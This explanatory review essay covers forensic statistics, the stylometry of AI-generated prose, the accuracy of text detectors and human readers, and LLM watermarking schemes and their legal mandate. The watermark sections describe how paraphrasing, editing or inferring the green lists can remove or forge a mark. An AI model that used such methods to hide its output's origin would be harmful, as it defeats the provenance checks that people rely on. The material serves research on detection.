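The FBI suspended the examinations after the review and ended them permanently in September 2005. It had done them in about 2,500 cases since the early 1980s, and lawyers had introduced the results at trial in fewer than 20% of those. The FBI (2007) said it stopped mainly because neither scientists nor manufacturers could definitively evaluate what a match meant. It said this while announcing a further review of old testimony, after journalists and the Innocence Project, a legal organization, had raised concerns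 about individual cases.

### Sally Clark and the 1 in 73 million

A very small probability can mislead a court even when no laboratory measurement is involved. In 1999 an English jury convicted Sally Clark, a solicitor, of murdering her two baby sons, who died in 1996 and 1998. The pediatrician Roy Meadow had testified that the chance of two cot deaths (sudden, unexplained infant deaths) in a family like hers was 1 in 73 million. He got this figure by squaring 1 in 8,543, an estimate of the chance of one cot death in an affluent, non-smoking family.

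That multiplication is valid only if a first cot death leaves the risk of a second unchanged. Siblings share genes and a home, so there was good reason to expect a higher risk in a family that had already lost a baby this way. The Royal Statistical Society objected publicly in 2001 that the figure had no statistical basis. The mathematician Ray Hill later estimated that a first cot death made a second 5 to 10 times more likely.

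Even a correct figure would only have been the probability that a family of this kind, chosen before any deaths had happened, would suffer two cot deaths. Treating that as the probability that Clark was innocent is known as the *prosecutor's fallacy*. Two babies had died, and it is also extremely rare for a mother to murder two of her babies, so the jury needed to know how likely each explanation was relative to the other.

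Hill estimated that double cot deaths outnumber double infant murders by a factor of between 4.5 and 9. If those were the only possible explanations and there were no other evidence, the probability of murder would be between 10% and 18%. The medical evidence could have raised or lowered that probability, but 1 in 73 million was not a sensible starting point for the jury.

The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions in 2003, mainly because a pathologist had failed to disclose test results that pointed to a bacterial infection in one of the boys. The judges added that the statistical evidence would probably have been enough on its own to quash them if the lawyers had argued it fully.

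### Reporting likelihood ratios and error rates

Cases like these strengthened the argument that experts should report a likelihood ratio and leave the final odds to the court. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes recommended this approach in a 2015 guideline. An expert who follows it has to consider at least two explanations. In Clark's case, the jury would have heard how rare double murder is as well as how rare double cot death is.

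The National Research Council illustrated the approach with invented numbers for bullet lead. Suppose that two bullets match 90% of the time if they come from the same uniform volume of lead and 0.2% of the time if they do not. The likelihood ratio for a match is then 0.90 divided by 0.002, or 450. An examiner could say that a match is 450 times more probable if the bullets share a source than if they do not, but not that the odds of a shared source are 450 to 1, because those odds also depend on the other evidence in the case, which a chemist has no special ability to judge. For real bullets neither percentage was available, so the review allowed examiners to say only that a match raised the odds of a shared source.

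A likelihood ratio is therefore only as reliable as the error rates behind it. In a 2016 report on forensic science, the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology argued that calling two samples indistinguishable is scientifically meaningless without an estimate of how often such judgments are wrong. The council wanted those estimates to come from tests in which examiners judge many samples of known origin.

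The samples also need to resemble those in real cases. Holmes and Tweedie describe an experiment by Sanford and colleagues, who asked students to describe a short video once in writing and once in speech. Four of the five habits the researchers counted differed significantly between the two versions. Someone who compared a suspect's spoken confession with the suspect's letters could therefore wrongly conclude that they came from different people. A validation study that used only letters would not reveal this problem.

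Statisticians disagree about whether an expert should give a single likelihood ratio. In *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017), Steven Lund and Hari Iyer of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology argued that Bayes' theorem is a rule for how one person updates their own beliefs. They said it does not justify a juror multiplying their prior odds by a ratio that depends on an expert's choices of data and model. Other reasonable choices may give very different ratios, so Lund and Iyer proposed that experts explore a range of plausible assumptions and show how much the ratio changes.

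Their critics, among them the forensic statisticians Colin Aitken and Franco Taroni, replied that a likelihood ratio was always meant to involve judgment. In their view, an expert who is unsure of a word's rate, for example, should average over the possible rates and report the single result. A range would leave the court, which knows less than the expert, to decide which end to believe.

The Federalist study gives some support to both sides. The Poisson formula treats an author's rate for a word as fixed, so Mosteller and Wallace also used the negative binomial, which lets the rate vary from one piece of writing to the next. For one essay known to be Hamilton's, switching from the negative binomial to the Poisson multiplied the odds by about 22,000. A jury would never hear about that choice, so the size of the change supports Lund and Iyer's demand that experts disclose it. However, the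 negative binomial fitted the actual counts better for some words, which gave an expert a reason to prefer its more cautious answer. Both formulas also gave the same author for every disputed paper, so the choice would matter most where the evidence was weak.

### Burrows's Delta and the style of AI prose

Mosteller and Wallace needed a separate probability model for each author. A simpler method, *Burrows's Delta*, measures how far apart any two texts are in their use of common words. O'Sullivan (2025), in *Stylometric comparisons of human versus AI-generated creative writing*, describes the calculation:

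1. List the most frequent words in the whole collection of texts, often the top 100. Most of them are function words.
2. Work out how often each word occurs in each text, relative to the text's length.
3. Convert each rate to a *z-score* by subtracting the word's average rate across the collection and dividing by its standard deviation.
4. For each word, take the difference between the two texts' z-scores and ignore its sign. Delta is the average of these differences.

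An invented example with only two words shows why the third step matters. The rates are per thousand words.

| Word | Average rate | Standard deviation | Text A | Text B | z-score, A | z-score, B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 60 | 10 | 70 | 55 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| but | 5 | 2 | 3 | 8 | −1.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Delta is the average of 1.5 and 2.5, or 2.0. Although the gap in raw rates is three times as large for "the", "but" contributes more to Delta because its rate normally varies so little.

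A low Delta means that two texts are similar in style. Delta is a distance, so a value of 2.0 can't be read as the probability that two texts have the same author. To get a likelihood ratio, an analyst would have to measure how often same-author and different-author pairs produce that value, using texts like the ones in question.

O'Sullivan applied Delta to short stories about a person who creates an artificial human. The collection contained 250 stories by crowdworkers, 80 by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 50 by a Llama 3 model. Stories by the same model formed tight groups, and GPT-4's were tighter than GPT-3.5's. The human stories were widely scattered, and a few GPT-3.5 stories were among them.

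These results show a difference between collections, but they give no error rate for a single story. O'Sullivan identified the groups on a tree diagram and a scatter plot instead of testing how often a rule would classify a new story correctly. The study also compared a few models, each writing many stories, with many people. One person's stories might form a tight group too. A typical story had between 150 and 500 words, so a word that occurs once in 500 words would often be absent by chance. O'Sullivan calls stylometry "wholly inadequate as the sole basis for accusation" in cases of student misconduct.

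Classifiers can get more information from a short text by combining many kinds of features. In *Stylometry recognizes human and LLM-generated texts in short samples*, Przystalski, Argasiński and colleagues (2025) used vocabulary, grammar and punctuation to classify ten-sentence passages. Their best classifier distinguished Wikipedia text from GPT-4's text on the same topics with 98% accuracy when half of the passages came from each source. If it were equally accurate on both kinds of text, its false positive rate would be 2%, the same as the university detector's in the earlier example.

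There is little reason to expect it to do that well on essays, though. Przystalski and colleagues' classifiers relied partly on features typical of encyclopedia writing, which has conventions that students do not follow. The researchers claim success only for "a well-defined text type".

Reinhart, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, controlled better for topic and genre. They took thousands of human texts, from academic articles to film scripts, gave six models the first 500 or so words of each, and asked them to continue in the same style. They could then compare each continuation with what the human author had written next, using 66 features of grammar and vocabulary.

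Chat models of the time wrote in clearly different ways from people, even with a human example to imitate. They used present participial clauses, such as "leaning on his agility", at two to five times the human rate, and 1.5 to 2 times as many nouns formed from verbs or adjectives, such as "destruction". GPT-4o used the passive voice without a named agent about half as often as people did. A classifier based on these features mislabeled 4.2% of the machine texts as human and 9.8% of the human texts as machine-written. Its training material contained six machine texts for every human one, which may have biased it toward labeling texts as machine-written. At that false positive rate, a university would wrongly flag about 93 of the 950 student essays in the earlier example.

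Reinhart and colleagues could also test where the habits came from, because Meta had released its Llama 3 models both before and after *instruction tuning*, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. Before this training, the models used most of the features at close to human rates. Afterward, their style was much less human, and making a model larger did not reverse the change. The habits therefore came largely from training the models to behave as assistants, and a change in that training could alter them.

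## Experiments: human readers and text detectors on the same texts

Burrows's Delta ignores word order, but most newer text detectors rely on a language model, which takes it into account. Researchers have repeatedly given the same texts to such detectors and to human readers. The two often respond to different features of the text, and how much they differ depends heavily on who the readers are.

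### How a text detector computes a score

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the preceding text. After "The cat sat on the", it might give "mat" a probability of 0.5 and "piano" a probability of 0.001. The *surprise* of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, which is about 0.7 nats for "mat" and 6.9 for "piano". The simplest detectors average the surprise over a whole text. A low average suggests that a machine wrote the text, because LLMs mostly produce tokens that language models rate as likely. Many studies instead report *perplexity*, which is e raised to the average surprise.

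Another useful measure is a word's rank in a model's list of predictions. *GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) describes a tool that colors each word by this rank. The ten most likely words are green, the rest of the top 100 yellow, the rest of the top 1,000 red and all others purple. Text from GPT-2, the leading model of the time, was mostly green and yellow. Human text used words from outside the top 100 about 2.4 times as often. The tool also shows the model's uncertainty before each word, because people sometimes choose an unlikely word even where that uncertainty is very low.

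Average surprise can mislead when the detector does not have the prompt. If someone asks an LLM for a story about a capybara that studies astronomy, the story will contain many surprising words even though an LLM wrote it. Binoculars, a detector from 2024, corrects for this with a second, closely related model. It divides one model's average surprise at the actual words by its average surprise at the words the other model predicts in the same places.

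In an invented example, a student's essay and an LLM's story about a capybara both have an average surprise of 3.0 nats, so surprise alone cannot separate them. The second figure is 2.9 for the essay and 3.8 for the story, because the story's odd subject makes the next word hard for both models to predict. Dividing surprise by the second figure gives 1.03 for the essay and 0.79 for the story, and the lower ratio points to a machine.

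Developers build a trained classifier by collecting many human-written and machine-written texts, labeling them, and adjusting a neural network until its predictions match the labels. Pangram, a commercial detector, is built this way. Nobody has to choose a statistic, because the network can use any difference between the two collections. A detector can therefore come to depend on line breaks and double spaces.

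The newest method is to ask a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable LLMs available. Desai and colleagues gave each model one document at a time, with instructions but no examples. The model had to list its observations, each with a quotation, whether it suggested human or AI writing, and how strongly. It then had to name the deciding factor and estimate the share of the prose that AI produced. Desai and colleagues counted a document as machine-written if the estimate was 0.5 or more.

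### Text that fools people can be easy for a classifier

A language model supplies probabilities, and a separate procedure, the *sampling method*, picks the next token from them. Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, compared three sampling methods on GPT-2, which has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens:

- Untruncated sampling draws from the whole vocabulary. Most tokens are very improbable, but together they add up, so the model regularly produces an odd word.
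- Top-k sampling draws only from the *k* likeliest tokens, here 40.
- Nucleus sampling keeps the likeliest tokens up to a combined probability, here 96%. The choice is therefore wide where the model is unsure and narrow where it is confident.

For each method, the researchers trained a classifier on about 250,000 excerpts generated by GPT-2 and as many from web pages. The web text was the kind GPT-2 had trained on, so the classifier could not succeed just by recognizing a difference in genre. The classifier was a version of BERT, a language model that developers often adapt for classification tasks.

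Ippolito and colleagues first recruited raters from an online job platform, who were right only about half the time. They then recruited university students and went through ten examples with them as a group. Each student saw the first 16 tokens of an excerpt and guessed, then saw a longer piece and guessed again, until the excerpt reached 192 tokens, or roughly 150 words. The table gives the accuracy at that length, where random guessing would score 50%. The last column gives results for a much simpler classifier that only counts words.

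| Sampling method | Students | BERT classifier | Word counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k (40 tokens) | 64% | 88% | 79% |
| Nucleus (96%) | 77% | 81% | 60% |
| Untruncated | 71% | 79% | 59% |

Students had the most trouble detecting top-k text, which the classifiers detected most easily. Restricting the model to likely words prevents the strange choices that a reader would notice, but it also leaves out rarer words that people use, and a reader is unlikely to notice that they are missing. The 500 most common first tokens accounted for about 80% of top-k excerpts, while it took at least 1,100 to cover the same share of human excerpts.

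The students did slightly better on nucleus text than on untruncated text, which does not fit a simple rule that machine-written text is easier to spot when it contains more unlikely words. However, the test used only 50 machine-written excerpts per method, and Ippolito and colleagues treat text from both methods as equally hard to spot.

People also caught errors that the classifiers missed. At least two students rejected a machine-written passage that called Atlanta the "information hub of the nation's capital", and another that drifted from topic to topic. The classifiers had labeled both as human-written. A fluent but empty article about the growth of art academies fooled the students, but a classifier caught it. The students also mistook some real web pages for machine text because of stray formatting. Random pairs of students agreed on only 59% of excerpts, although the best students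 were right at least 85% of the time.

Most of the classifiers were accurate only on the kind of text they were trained on. One trained on untruncated text was right 48% of the time on top-k text. On average, it gave the excerpts a 7% probability of being machine-written, although half of them were. It had presumably learned to associate odd words with machines, and top-k text has fewer odd words than human text. A classifier trained on nucleus text, however, was right 78 to 81% of the time on all three kinds.

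GPT-2 is long obsolete, and current LLMs rarely make the mistakes that let the students recognize its text. The 2019 result still matters because it shows how making text more convincing to readers can strengthen its statistical signature. Today's chat models have a signature for a different reason, since much of their style comes from instruction tuning.

### Showing readers the statistics

Gehrmann and colleagues tested whether people could use the colors in their tool. They asked 35 students in a language-processing class to judge five texts without the colors and then, after a short tutorial, five texts with them. The students had 90 seconds. In each round, two texts came from the *New York Times*, two from GPT-2 and one from Heliograf, which the *Washington Post* used for routine reports on sports and elections.

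The students' accuracy rose from 54% to 72%. The starting score was below the 60% a student would have gotten by calling every text fake, since three of the five texts were machine-written. The students had been especially trusting of Heliograf, accepting 69% of its texts as real. The study had no group that completed both rounds without the colors, so practice and the tutorial may explain part of the improvement.

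The underlying statistic also worked less well on other texts. With the four color groups as features, Gehrmann and colleagues separated human-written from machine-written articles with an AUROC of 0.87. Ippolito and colleagues used the same features on their own excerpts and got between 0.52 and 0.56, barely better than chance. They think the results differed because Gehrmann and colleagues had taken their human texts from children's books, scientific abstracts and newspapers, which differ from GPT-2's usual output in genre as well as in authorship.

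### Readers who know what to look for

Later models made the task harder for ordinary readers. *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2023) reports the six self-presentation experiments in which people did little better than guessing. They relied on the wrong clues, taking first-person pronouns, contractions and mentions of family as signs of a human author, although LLMs produce all of these easily.

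The 60-article test by Russell and colleagues showed that experience with LLMs makes a large difference. They then gave the five experienced readers four more sets of 60, for a total of 300 articles. Half of each set came from eight American newspapers and magazines. An LLM wrote the other half, using the same titles and subtitles and aiming for similar lengths, so the topic could not reveal the source. For each article, the readers gave a verdict and a confidence rating, highlighted the passages that had influenced them, and wrote a paragraph of explanation, without ever learning whether they had been right.

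The majority vote of the five readers was correct for 299 of the 300 articles. It missed one by o1-pro, an OpenAI model that came out during the study, and flagged no human article. With only 150 human articles, the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 2%. On the same articles, Pangram caught 98% of the machine-written ones and wrongly flagged 2% of the human ones, while Binoculars caught 67% and wrongly flagged about 1%. Two of the five sets contained articles that the researchers had disguised, which reduced the accuracy of most detectors far more than that of the vote.

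Individual readers were less dependable. They caught between 59% and 97% of the machine-written articles and wrongly flagged between 1% and 12% of the human ones. One reader took slang and contractions as evidence of a human author and caught only 5 of 30 undisguised articles by o1-pro. Voting could correct for such mistakes because the readers relied on different clues. For instance, two thirds of the undisguised articles by GPT-4o and Claude in the first two sets mentioned someone called Emily or Sarah, but only one reader noticed typical AI names.

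The experienced readers were a selected group. One of them stood out in a pilot test, and Russell and colleagues then looked for people with similar backgrounds. All four recruits also did well, which supports the idea that experience matters. However, they used LLMs for jobs such as editing and copywriting, so they may already have been unusually careful readers. The articles were short, professionally edited and in American English, and the readers might do worse on student essays.

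The Japanese study in which stylometry far outperformed human readers seems to show the opposite. *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle* (Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared 100 comments people had submitted to government consultations with 350 comments by seven LLMs. Its classifier used the frequencies of function words, pairs of adjacent parts of speech, and patterns within phrases. It misclassified only one of the 450 texts, labeling a human comment as machine-written.

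The researchers then showed eight of the texts, one from each LLM and one by a person, to 403 members of the public. About 12% of the answers were "neither". Half of the rest were right, the same as would be expected from guessing. The human comment did no better than the others, with 45% of participants attributing it to a person and 48% to an AI. (The article's text gives 31.5% instead of 45%, and later work has repeated that figure, but the article's table shows 182 of 403 people.) The comment by OpenAI's o1 was the most deceptive, with 59% thinking a person had written it.

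The comparison favored the classifier, which learned from 449 labeled comments before it judged each new one, while the participants saw eight comments and no answers. Each model was also represented by a single comment, so o1's success may have been due to that comment rather than to the model. Zaitsu and colleagues did not select people for experience with LLMs, and their result agrees with that of the inexperienced readers in Russell and colleagues' study. Neither study shows that people cannot see the difference, and it is unknown whether people who often write with LLMs could have seen it in the Japanese study.

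### Frontier models as detectors

Russell and colleagues also tried to pass their readers' skill on to an LLM by giving GPT-4o a guide compiled from the readers' explanations. GPT-4o caught 78% of the machine-written articles at best, and wrongly flagged 11% of the human-written ones.

Two years later, frontier models can detect machine-written text without such a guide. Desai and colleagues tested ten of them on 36,427 documents from 24 public collections, which included student essays, news, fiction and peer reviews. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully machine-written documents, as did Pangram 4.1. Of the 9,687 English documents written by people, Carbon wrongly flagged one and Pangram none.

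Zero errors in 9,687 documents is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.03%. At that rate, the university with 1,000 essays, 50 of them written by an LLM, would catch about 48 of the 50 and wrongly flag one student in every three or four batches. The detector in the earlier example wrongly flagged 19 students in a single batch.

Several details limit how far this result generalizes. Desai and colleagues excluded 2,002 human documents because they suspected machine translation or other contamination. With those included, Carbon's error rate was about 0.3%. The result also depends heavily on the model, since DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheaper model, flagged about 2% of the 9,687 documents. One of the twelve authors works at Pangram, which gives the company an interest in the comparison, though the study's main finding is that general-purpose models now match its product.

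The collections were public, so the models may have seen some of the documents in training. Desai and colleagues checked this with 200 stories that appeared or were produced after two of the models had finished training. Accuracy on prose fell by less than two percentage points, so memorization is unlikely to explain the result.

They suggest that exposure to machine-written text helps explain the progress. Models now train on a web that contains a lot of it, 31% of good-quality text from August 2026 by one estimate. If so, the models improved for much the same reason that frequent users of LLMs outperform other readers.

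### Evidence that a person can check

*The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) criticizes detectors for returning only a label and a probability, which leaves an accused writer with nothing to examine. A plagiarism checker, by contrast, can show the copied passage. The criticism applies less to frontier models, which quote the words behind a verdict. For one story that a person wrote from an AI's idea, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly attributed the prose to a human and quoted the slip "mistook greatness with size" as a deciding factor.

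A teacher can check that the phrase is in the story and is ungrammatical. Being able to check an explanation makes some bad reasons easy to reject. If a detector's explanation cited a double space, the teacher could see at once that it had nothing to do with authorship. But a quotation from the text is weaker evidence than a plagiarism match, which points to an outside document. The teacher would also need the slip's likelihood ratio to know how much it counts, and a persuasive explanation may make people forget to ask for one.

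The explanations also may not give the real reasons for the verdicts. In nearly 10% of its explanations for fully human texts, Claude Opus 5.5 cited a date as a sign that the text was older than LLMs. Desai and colleagues took 190 documents that mentioned a year and changed every year to 2026. At most four of the verdicts on prose changed, no more than when they ran the same test twice on the original texts. The date therefore rarely decided the verdict, even if the explanation mentioned it.

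Models that reach the same verdict also give different reasons for it. Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol agreed on who wrote the prose in 97% of about 2,850 documents. On a scale from 0 to 1, the observations they listed overlapped by 0.76, and the ones they named as decisive overlapped by 0.63. Reviewers can use an explanation to find passages that deserve a closer look, but they should not treat it as a record of how the model reached its answer.

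### Non-native and autistic writers

The best-known failure of text detectors is that they mistake the work of second-language writers for AI text. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on essays by American eighth-graders and on 91 essays for the TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. The detectors made almost no mistakes on the American essays. On the TOEFL essays, the average false positive rate was 61%, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing and Information Ecosystems* (Liang, 2025). Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 18 were flagged by all seven detectors and 89 by at least one.

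The 18 essays had a significantly lower perplexity than the others, which suggests that the detectors were reacting to a limited vocabulary. To test this, Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT make the word choice in the TOEFL essays more like a native speaker's, and the detectors flagged significantly fewer of them. Simplifying the vocabulary of the American essays made the detectors flag more of them. An essay could therefore look more human to the detectors after an LLM had edited it.

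*Style as a Confound* (2026) points out that a gap between two groups of writers need not come from their command of English, since the groups may also differ in subject matter, the conventions of their field or personal habits. The TOEFL essays and the eighth-graders' essays, for example, were written by different age groups for different tasks. The paper therefore proposes comparing detector scores for the same academic document before and after a professional editor has corrected the language, which keeps the author and the content constant. The rewriting experiment by Liang and colleagues is similar, but the editor was an LLM and may have introduced its own signature.

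Later evidence suggests that the problem has shrunk, at least for longer texts. Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, responded that its false positive rate was significantly higher for non-native writers only in texts under 300 words, its recommended minimum. This is plausible because short texts contain less evidence, but Turnitin was assessing its own product.

Desai and colleagues used collections that include 657 essays by English learners. If all of these were among the 9,687 human documents, as their language suggests, Pangram flagged none of them and Carbon flagged at most one. Even allowing for chance, the true rate of false flags for such essays would be below 1%, compared with 61% for the detectors of 2023. A frontier model can also treat a learner's grammatical mistakes as evidence of a human author, as in the story about greatness and size, whereas a perplexity score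 mainly penalizes plain vocabulary.

This result comes from one collection of essays and may not hold for other groups of writers. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* notes anecdotal reports that both people and detectors mistake autistic writing for AI output. Low average error rates cannot rule this out, because a small group can have a high false positive rate without changing the average much.

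### Edited text and new text

Detectors miss much more AI prose when a person and an LLM have both worked on a text. Desai and colleagues tested detectors on 8,539 documents in which a person supplied the ideas and an LLM wrote, rewrote or polished the prose. Carbon labeled 81% of these as AI prose, compared with 97% of the fully machine-written documents. ProseLens, a trained classifier that did almost as well as Pangram on fully machine-written text, labeled only 46% of the mixed documents as AI prose.

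Detectors are hard to score on edited texts partly because there is no agreed definition of AI writing. Desai and colleagues counted any text that had passed through an LLM, including one set in which the lightest edits changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram labels a text AI-assisted only when the editing exceeds a certain amount, so the researchers did not score it on these documents. If a detector did not flag an essay in which an LLM had fixed a few commas, that would be an error under the first definition and correct under the second. A university has to choose a definition before it can interpret an error rate for edited essays.

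In November 2026, Desai and colleagues collected 1,000 American news articles and opinion pieces published after every model in the test was released. Pangram labeled 812 as human and 188 as machine-written. Carbon flagged 0.5% of the 812 as machine-written, nearly fifty times its rate on the older human documents, and flagged only 78% of the 188. Three other frontier models flagged between 2% and 5% of the articles Pangram labeled human.

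These figures measure agreement with Pangram, since no one knows for certain who wrote the articles. Some of the disagreements may be Pangram's mistakes, and some may involve LLMs too new for any detector to recognize. The old human documents were easier to check because many dated from before LLMs were common. A university that tests a detector on current essays also cannot be certain who wrote them. If Carbon's true false positive rate on new essays were 0.5%, it would wrongly flag about five of the 950 students. At the rate measured on the older documents, it would wrongly flag about one student in every ten batches of that size.

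## Planted signals: watermarks and hidden phrases

Researchers have to test a text detector on human writing to learn how often it wrongly flags people, and the rate can change with the writers, the genre or the year. An overseer who plants a signal can avoid much of this problem. If the signal is chosen at random without the writers' knowledge, it cannot depend on how they write, so the overseer can calculate how often it would appear by chance before seeing any text.

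In *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025) explain why past human writing is a poor substitute for this calculation. A phrase that appears in only 1% of old peer reviews may be the habit of a few reviewers, and a test for it would flag them repeatedly. Reviewers also pick up new phrases over time, some of them from LLMs.

### The green-list watermark

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described a watermark that a model's developer adds while the model is generating text. Each new token involves five steps:

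1. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, as it would without a watermark. A higher score means a higher probability.
2. A program turns the preceding token, usually together with a secret key, into a seed for a pseudorandom number generator.
3. The generator splits the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list, here of equal size.
4. The program adds a constant, such as 2, to the score of every green token and converts the scores into probabilities.
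5. The program draws the next token using these probabilities.

Adding 2 to a green token's score multiplies its odds against any red token by about 7.4. If "overcast" and "gray" are the only plausible next words and are equally likely, each has a probability of 50%. When only "gray" is green, its probability rises to 88%. The watermark has much less effect where one word is clearly right. A red word with a probability of 99% would fall only to 93%, even if all the alternatives were green.

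Checking a text doesn't require the model. Anyone with the key can repeat steps 2 and 3 for each token and count how many tokens are green. In unmarked text each token has a 50% chance of being green, so a text of *T* tokens should contain about *T*/2 green ones, with a standard deviation of √*T*/2. The test measures how many standard deviations the actual count, *G*, lies above that average:

z = (G − T/2) / (√T/2)

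For 200 tokens, the expected number of green tokens is 100 and the standard deviation is 7.07. If 130 tokens are green, z is 30 divided by 7.07, or about 4.2. Unmarked text would score that high about once in 100,000 tries.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues flagged texts with a z above 4, which gives a calculated false positive rate of 3 in 100,000. They tested the watermark on about 500 news-like passages of roughly 200 tokens from a small open model. The passages contained 159.5 green tokens on average, for a z of 8.4, and the test caught 98.4% of them. It flagged none of the human-written comparison passages, though 500 passages are far too few to confirm such a low false positive rate.

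With these figures, a flag has a likelihood ratio of about 30,000. If all 50 machine-written essays in the university's batch of 1,000 came from the marked model, the odds that a flagged essay was machine-written would be about 1,600 to 1, compared with a little over 2 to 1 for the detector in the first example. But if only five of the 50 came from that model, the test would catch about five and miss the other 45. Nearly all flagged essays would still be machine-written, but the lack of a flag would be very weak evidence that a person wrote the essay.

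### What breaks the calculation

The formula treats each token as a separate coin flip, which is wrong when a text repeats itself. If "Obama" is on the green list that follows "Barack", every mention of "Barack Obama" adds another green token, although the generator made only one random choice. *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues, 2023) describes an extreme example, 256 tokens of repetitive unmarked text. According to the formula, the chance of such a high score was 10⁻²¹.

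The remedy is to count each combination of a token and its preceding context only once. Fernandez and colleagues found that false positive rates then matched the theory. But several essays by one student are still not fully independent tests under the same key, because the student's favorite phrases will get the same green or red labels in each essay.

Short texts cause missed detections instead. When half of the vocabulary is green, z cannot exceed √*T*, so a 15-token answer could not reach 4 even if every token were green. In Kirchenbauer and colleagues' experiment, about 80% of tokens were green on average, and at that rate a text needs roughly 45 tokens to reach 4.

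Low-entropy text, in which each word is easy to predict from the words before it, is also hard to watermark because the model has few plausible words to choose from. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that the passages their test missed typically had low entropy, such as near-copies of memorized news stories. The test missed none of the three quarters of passages with the highest entropy.

Checking a text against more keys also raises the chance of a false match. *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (2025) proves an upper bound on false positives that rises with the number of keys tested. If a company gave each of 10,000 users a separate key and checked an unmarked text against all of them at a threshold of z = 4, the chance of at least one match would be about a quarter. The company would need a much higher threshold before accusing a particular user.

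Editing weakens the mark gradually. Kirchenbauer and colleagues considered a 1,000-token text in which every token was green. An attacker who knows the lists and changes 200 tokens can turn at most 400 red, because each change also alters the list for the next token. The remaining 600 green tokens still give a z-score of 6.3. Having another LLM paraphrase the text is much easier and can weaken the mark more.

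Someone who discovers the lists could also write text that passes as the model's. The false positive rate would not apply to that text, because it is calculated for writers who don't know the rule. Kirchenbauer and colleagues point out that an attacker could work out some of the lists by recording which words tend to follow which in the model's output. This is harder if the lists depend on more than one preceding token, but editing then damages the mark more easily.

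### SynthID-Text in Gemini

The green-list method sometimes makes a less suitable word more likely, which can reduce text quality. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) presents SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method that can avoid this. It chooses each token by a tournament. The key and the last four tokens determine a random-looking score of 0 or 1 for every token in the vocabulary. The program draws candidates using the model's own probabilities, pairs them up, and keeps the one with the higher score from each pair, breaking ties at random. The winners are paired again in further rounds, with fresh scores each time, until one token is left.

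Suppose again that "overcast" and "gray" each have a probability of 50%, and that the tournament has one round. Half the time, the program draws the same word twice and that word wins. Otherwise, the scores determine the winner. Because the scores are random, each word still wins half the time, averaged over many contexts. But the winner has a score of 1 in 62.5% of cases, compared with 50% for a word chosen without the tournament. Someone with the key can measure that excess over a long text, and extra rounds provide more evidence per word.

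Google tested the method on live users of its Gemini chatbot. It sent a random share of queries to a marked model and an equal number to an unmarked one, then compared how often people clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Over about 20 million responses, the thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher for the marked model and the thumbs-down rate 0.02% lower. Neither difference was statistically significant. Dathathri and colleagues also had raters compare a smaller model's marked and unmarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side. The raters showed no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality.

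This is strong field evidence that the mark did not affect users' ratings, but weaker evidence that nobody could notice it, because users were judging whether an answer was good and had not been asked to look for a pattern. The tested version also somewhat reduces the variety among answers to the same prompt, so someone who collected many answers might be able to measure a difference without the key. The cryptographic watermarks of Christ and colleagues rule this out for anyone with realistic computing power.

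Google adopted SynthID-Text for Gemini after the test, and *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) describes related Google DeepMind systems for images, video and audio. Anthropic now also uses a version of the text method, according to its *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026) reports that by late November 2026 much of Claude's text carried the mark, but most people still had no way to test for it. In August Anthropic had promised a detection service for outside users. Developers tightly restrict access to their keys and detectors because unlimited access to a detector would help an attacker learn how to remove the mark.

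Even with such a service, a positive result would show only that Claude was probably involved. Anthropic states that the test cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. A negative result would not show that a person wrote the text, because another company's model would use a different key or method. The mark is also weak in short answers, factual passages and computer code.

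Proofreading usually leaves few of Claude's word choices for the test to find, though Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) notes that it can still trigger a detection. A translation carries the full watermark because Claude chooses every word. The test could therefore give the same correct result for a student who wrote an essay in Spanish and had Claude translate it as for one who had Claude write the whole essay.

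### The legal duty to mark AI output

Anthropic introduced its watermark to comply with Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act. The article requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output as artificially generated or manipulated, in a machine-readable format. The Free Press Journal notes that providers must do this only as far as it is technically feasible.

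The EU amended the Act in July 2026. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), systems placed on the market on or after August 2, 2026 had to comply with Article 50(2) from that day, and older systems had until December 2, 2026. Both dates have passed. Providers that fail to comply risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply. The European Commission finalized it on June 10, 2026, and both the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged it adequate. Providers that sign it can use it to demonstrate compliance, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Anthropic says the code has around 190 signatories.

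Another law firm, Faegre Drinker (2026), explains that the code generally calls for several layers of marking. An image file can contain both a signed note about its origin and a watermark in the picture. Plain text has no place for such a note, so a mark that survives copying and pasting has to be in the words.

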